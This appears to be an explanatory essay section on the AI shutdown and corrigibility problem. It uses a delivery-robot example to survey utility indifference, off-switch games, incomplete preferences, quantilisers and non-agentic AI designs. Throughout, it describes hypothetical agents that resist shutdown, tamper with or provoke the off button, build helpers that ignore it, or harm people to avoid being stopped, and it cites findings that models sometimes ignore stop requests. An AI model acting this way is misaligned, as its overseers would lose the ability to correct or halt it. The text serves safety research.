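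A system can also store a target without stabilising it. The planning robot stores its target in the directory but does nothing to protect it, so a changed entry stays changed. Another robot might compare the directory with a backup every night and restore the old address. Both robots would deliver to the new address on the first day after the intervention, so researchers would have to keep watching after that to detect the difference.

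## Can an agent overcome obstacles and still accept correction?

Suppose the planning robot is halfway to the parcel point when its operator tells it to stop. The building's owners want the robot to obey, though they also want it to get past a closed corridor. Its delivery rate should stay close to 1 when a barrier falls across its route, but drop to 0 when the operator tells it to stop. Selective robustness is this combination of reaching a target despite ordinary obstacles and letting people correct the agent.

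### Why it is hard to specify

An order to stop is an obstacle to the robot's delivery, just as a barrier is. The order differs in who gave it and why, but the robot's target includes neither of these facts. An order and an accidental obstacle can even look identical. An operator might push a trolley across the corridor to stop the robot, and a cleaner might leave a trolley in the same place by accident. The robot should wait in the first case and find another route in the second.

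The robot also has to recognise false orders, or any passer-by could stop it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models and found that, on average, they failed to comply with genuine requests to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. When the agents couldn't check where a request came from, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to be the easiest to stop with unauthorised ones.

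An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for driving past the operator. But it would still deliver more parcels by avoiding correction, so it would have a reason to look for ways that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to resist in the first place. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

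- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or try to get people to press it.
- Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Even the first requirement needs more detail. A robot told to stop might block a fire exit if it halts on the spot, but to drive somewhere safe first, it has to keep running after the order.

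### Utility indifference

Suppose the robot expects to deliver 10 parcels today, but there is a 50% chance that the operator will press the button before it starts. By interfering with the button, it can cut that chance to 10%, at the cost of the time it takes to deliver one parcel. The owners try to make the robot obey by giving it a reward worth *c* parcels for shutting down after a press. Its options are then worth

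leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c*

interfere: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c*

Interfering is the better option for the robot if *c* is below 7.75. If *c* is above 10.25, the robot would instead provoke the operator, provided that this took the same amount of time and raised the chance of a press to 90%. The less time these manipulations take, the closer *c* has to be to 10 to prevent them, and the right value changes whenever the robot's prospects do.

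Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They warn that an agent rewarded too highly for shutdown might do harm to make people switch it off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) considers this problem less serious and recommends making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that worked out how to escape human control would then shut itself down instead of harming people.

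*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from an AI whose guard has a finger on a detonator. The AI has a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard, unless it is indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the reward for shutting down adjusts to the agent's first action, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 to the robot and interfering is worth 9, whether or not the button is pressed. The robot therefore leaves the button alone, however much it could change the odds of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down after a press and never gives up any of its normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

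The main objection follows from the same theorem. Because the agent won't sacrifice anything for the button, it won't make even a tiny effort to keep the button effective. Suppose the robot programs a helper robot, and making the helper obey the button would take an extra second. The first robot will skip that step, because the adjusted reward makes up for whatever it loses by being harder to shut down. Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, because the compensation is central to the method. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

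The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead to strange schemes. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its own button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, and because the agent assumes the button stays unpressed, it values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve this problem.

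### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that, unlike the indifferent robot, can learn about its goal from the operator's decision. It tries to maximise the operator's utility without knowing exactly what the operator values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the operator to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a utility of 0.

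Suppose the delivery robot thinks there is an 80% chance that a delivery is worth 10 to the operator and a 20% chance that it is worth −30, perhaps because there is an evacuation that the robot can't detect. Delivering at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If the robot waits, an operator who knows the situation will allow only a good delivery, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person to decide is never worse than the robot's other options if the person always decides rationally. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

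But people make mistakes. If the operator makes the wrong decision at some fixed rate, whether the robot should wait depends on how confident it is:

| Robot's confidence that the delivery is good | Value of delivering at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

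Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that a robot will defer to someone who isn't fully rational only if it is uncertain.

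A very confident agent has little reason to defer to people who sometimes get things wrong. This can be appropriate. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But it is dangerous if the agent is confident about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is certain it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

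Another problem arises when the agent and the person know different things. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI may avoid shutdown even if the person is rational and the two have the same interests. For example, the robot might see that an evacuation has ended before the operator finds out. Driving on might then be best for the operator, who can't easily tell this robot from one that is mistaken.

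Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends the uncertainty approach by arguing that a request to shut down is strong evidence that something may be badly wrong. Suppose the robot is 99% confident that the delivery is harmless, and the operator is wrong 10% of the time. An order to stop raises the robot's estimated probability of harm from 1% to about 8%. If the harm is worth −30, carrying on has an expected value of about 6.7, so the robot ignores the order. If the harm is worth −200, the expected value is −7.5, so the robot stops. The approach therefore works better when the possible harm is severe.

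This reply assumes the agent cares about the harm. Thorstad thinks an agent that doesn't always do what people want may still care enough about the harm to stop, just as Thorstad's dog doesn't always obey but won't eat its owner. But developers can't rely on that concern as a safeguard against an agent with bad values, because only an agent with fairly good values would have it.

### Incomplete preferences about how long to run

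The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent caring about people. It relies on incomplete preferences, which *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates with ice cream. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint choc chip, but always choose mint choc chip over plain mint. No utility function can represent the random choices as indifference, because pistachio would need the same value as two flavours with different values.

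Thornley would train agents to have preferences between runs that last equally long before shutdown, but none between a shorter run and a longer one, however good or bad either is.

Suppose the delivery robot can either allow a shutdown or spend some of its time resisting. These are Thornley's numbers, with parcels in place of paperclips:

| Option | Parcels if shut down early | Parcels if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected parcels |
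|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of parcels will resist shutdown. Thornley's robot compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more parcel than resisting would at both run lengths, so it allows shutdown.

Although the robot has no preference between different lengths, it won't necessarily choose at random between allowing and resisting. In realistic situations, either choice could lead to either length, so the robot is choosing between two sets of odds over the same lengths, and it can prefer one set to the other.

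Thornley's proof also assumes that a competent agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. Someone who has no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel, for example, won't bribe the ice cream seller to favour one of them. Together with some other conditions, this assumption implies that the agent never resists shutdown when allowing it would be better for at least one run length and worse for none. Thornley thinks this covers almost every situation, because resisting uses up resources. One exception is that the robot might stack parcels in front of its off switch because that was the most convenient place for them. Thornley would guard against such accidents by providing several ways to shut the agent down.

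Another worry, based on the coherence arguments, is that people could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades. To prevent this, the agent might complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have such preferences by reducing their reward when they repeatedly chose runs of the same length. The agents couldn't remember their earlier choices, so they had to learn to choose at random. In small grids they hadn't seen before, they collected about 75% of the coins available in the time they had chosen and scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. A language model that answered multiple-choice versions of the task collected all the available coins and scored 0.96 for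 neutrality. These results show that the training works in simple settings, but not that it would stop a capable agent from resisting shutdown.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality reduces performance. Even if pressing a button would give a fully neutral agent enough time to collect a thousand more coins, it would press the button in only half of its runs. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best result for the run length it chose. They accept the loss because an agent that always preferred longer runs would be liable to resist shutdown.

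Thornley's agents can also be reckless. In one example, an agent steals $2 instead of earning $1, even though the theft will almost certainly get it shut down before it can make another $100. Thornley replies that people can then retrain the agent to avoid theft. This is a good reply when the damage is small, but retraining helps little if the agent does something irreversible before anyone stops it.

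The proposal covers shutdown better than other kinds of correction. If the operator changes the parcel point's address while the robot is running, the length of the run stays the same, so the robot may still prefer to keep its old target. The operator would have to shut the robot down before changing the address.

### Limiting the property itself

Developers could also build systems whose behaviour is less robustly goal-directed. For example, they could give an agent a modest target, such as delivering one parcel by six o'clock. Cullen and colleagues mention a proposal for utility functions with a time limit, which would make an agent prefer to shut down after a certain period. But such an agent may still resist being shut down before its deadline. It is also unsuitable for work with no natural end, such as keeping a power grid running.

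Another way is to limit how hard the agent searches for a good plan. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of the plans that an ordinary worker might try. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 obstructs the operator, the quantiliser picks such a plan at most 1% of the time. An agent that always chose the best plan would obstruct the operator every time if doing so led to the most deliveries.

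The quantiliser rarely finds exceptional solutions. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, it finds such a plan at most once in 100,000 attempts. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* describes the hardest scientific tasks as ones where very few possible sequences of actions succeed.

If a user runs the quantiliser many times and keeps the plan with the best predicted result, they restore much of the optimisation that the quantiliser was supposed to limit. In 100 runs, there could be a 63% chance that at least one plan obstructs the operator, and if obstruction increases deliveries, the user's selection will favour that plan.

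The researcher Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task. In the office building, one service might plan a route, another might drive the robot along a single corridor, and a third might check the label on the parcel. Each would stop when it finished its task, and none would need a target beyond that task. The owners would give up some speed and coordination, especially on large research projects.

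They could restore both by writing a scaffold, a program that calls the services again after every failure until the parcel arrives. The whole system would then be robustly goal-directed, as the robot adviser and its porter were. But if the scaffold is short and simple, people know which part makes the system persist, and can read it and switch it off. This advantage disappears if the owners replace the scaffold with a capable AI model that decides what to do next.

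In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further and proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could suggest the most informative experiment, but people or other systems would have to run it and deal with any problems. That would make it a poor fit for jobs that need constant quick reactions, such as driving the robot. One commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* guesses that systems that aren't primarily goal-directed could still be good at defending people against ones that are. Another replies that humans aren't generally safe either, so giving decisions back to them removes only part of the danger.

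A scaffold could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to get the parcel delivered and carrying out that action. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Such a guardrail could give the delivery robot selective robustness from outside, by allowing detours around barriers and blocking detours around the operator. This would work only if the guardrail's definition of harm included avoiding correction and it could distinguish the operator's trolley from the cleaner's.
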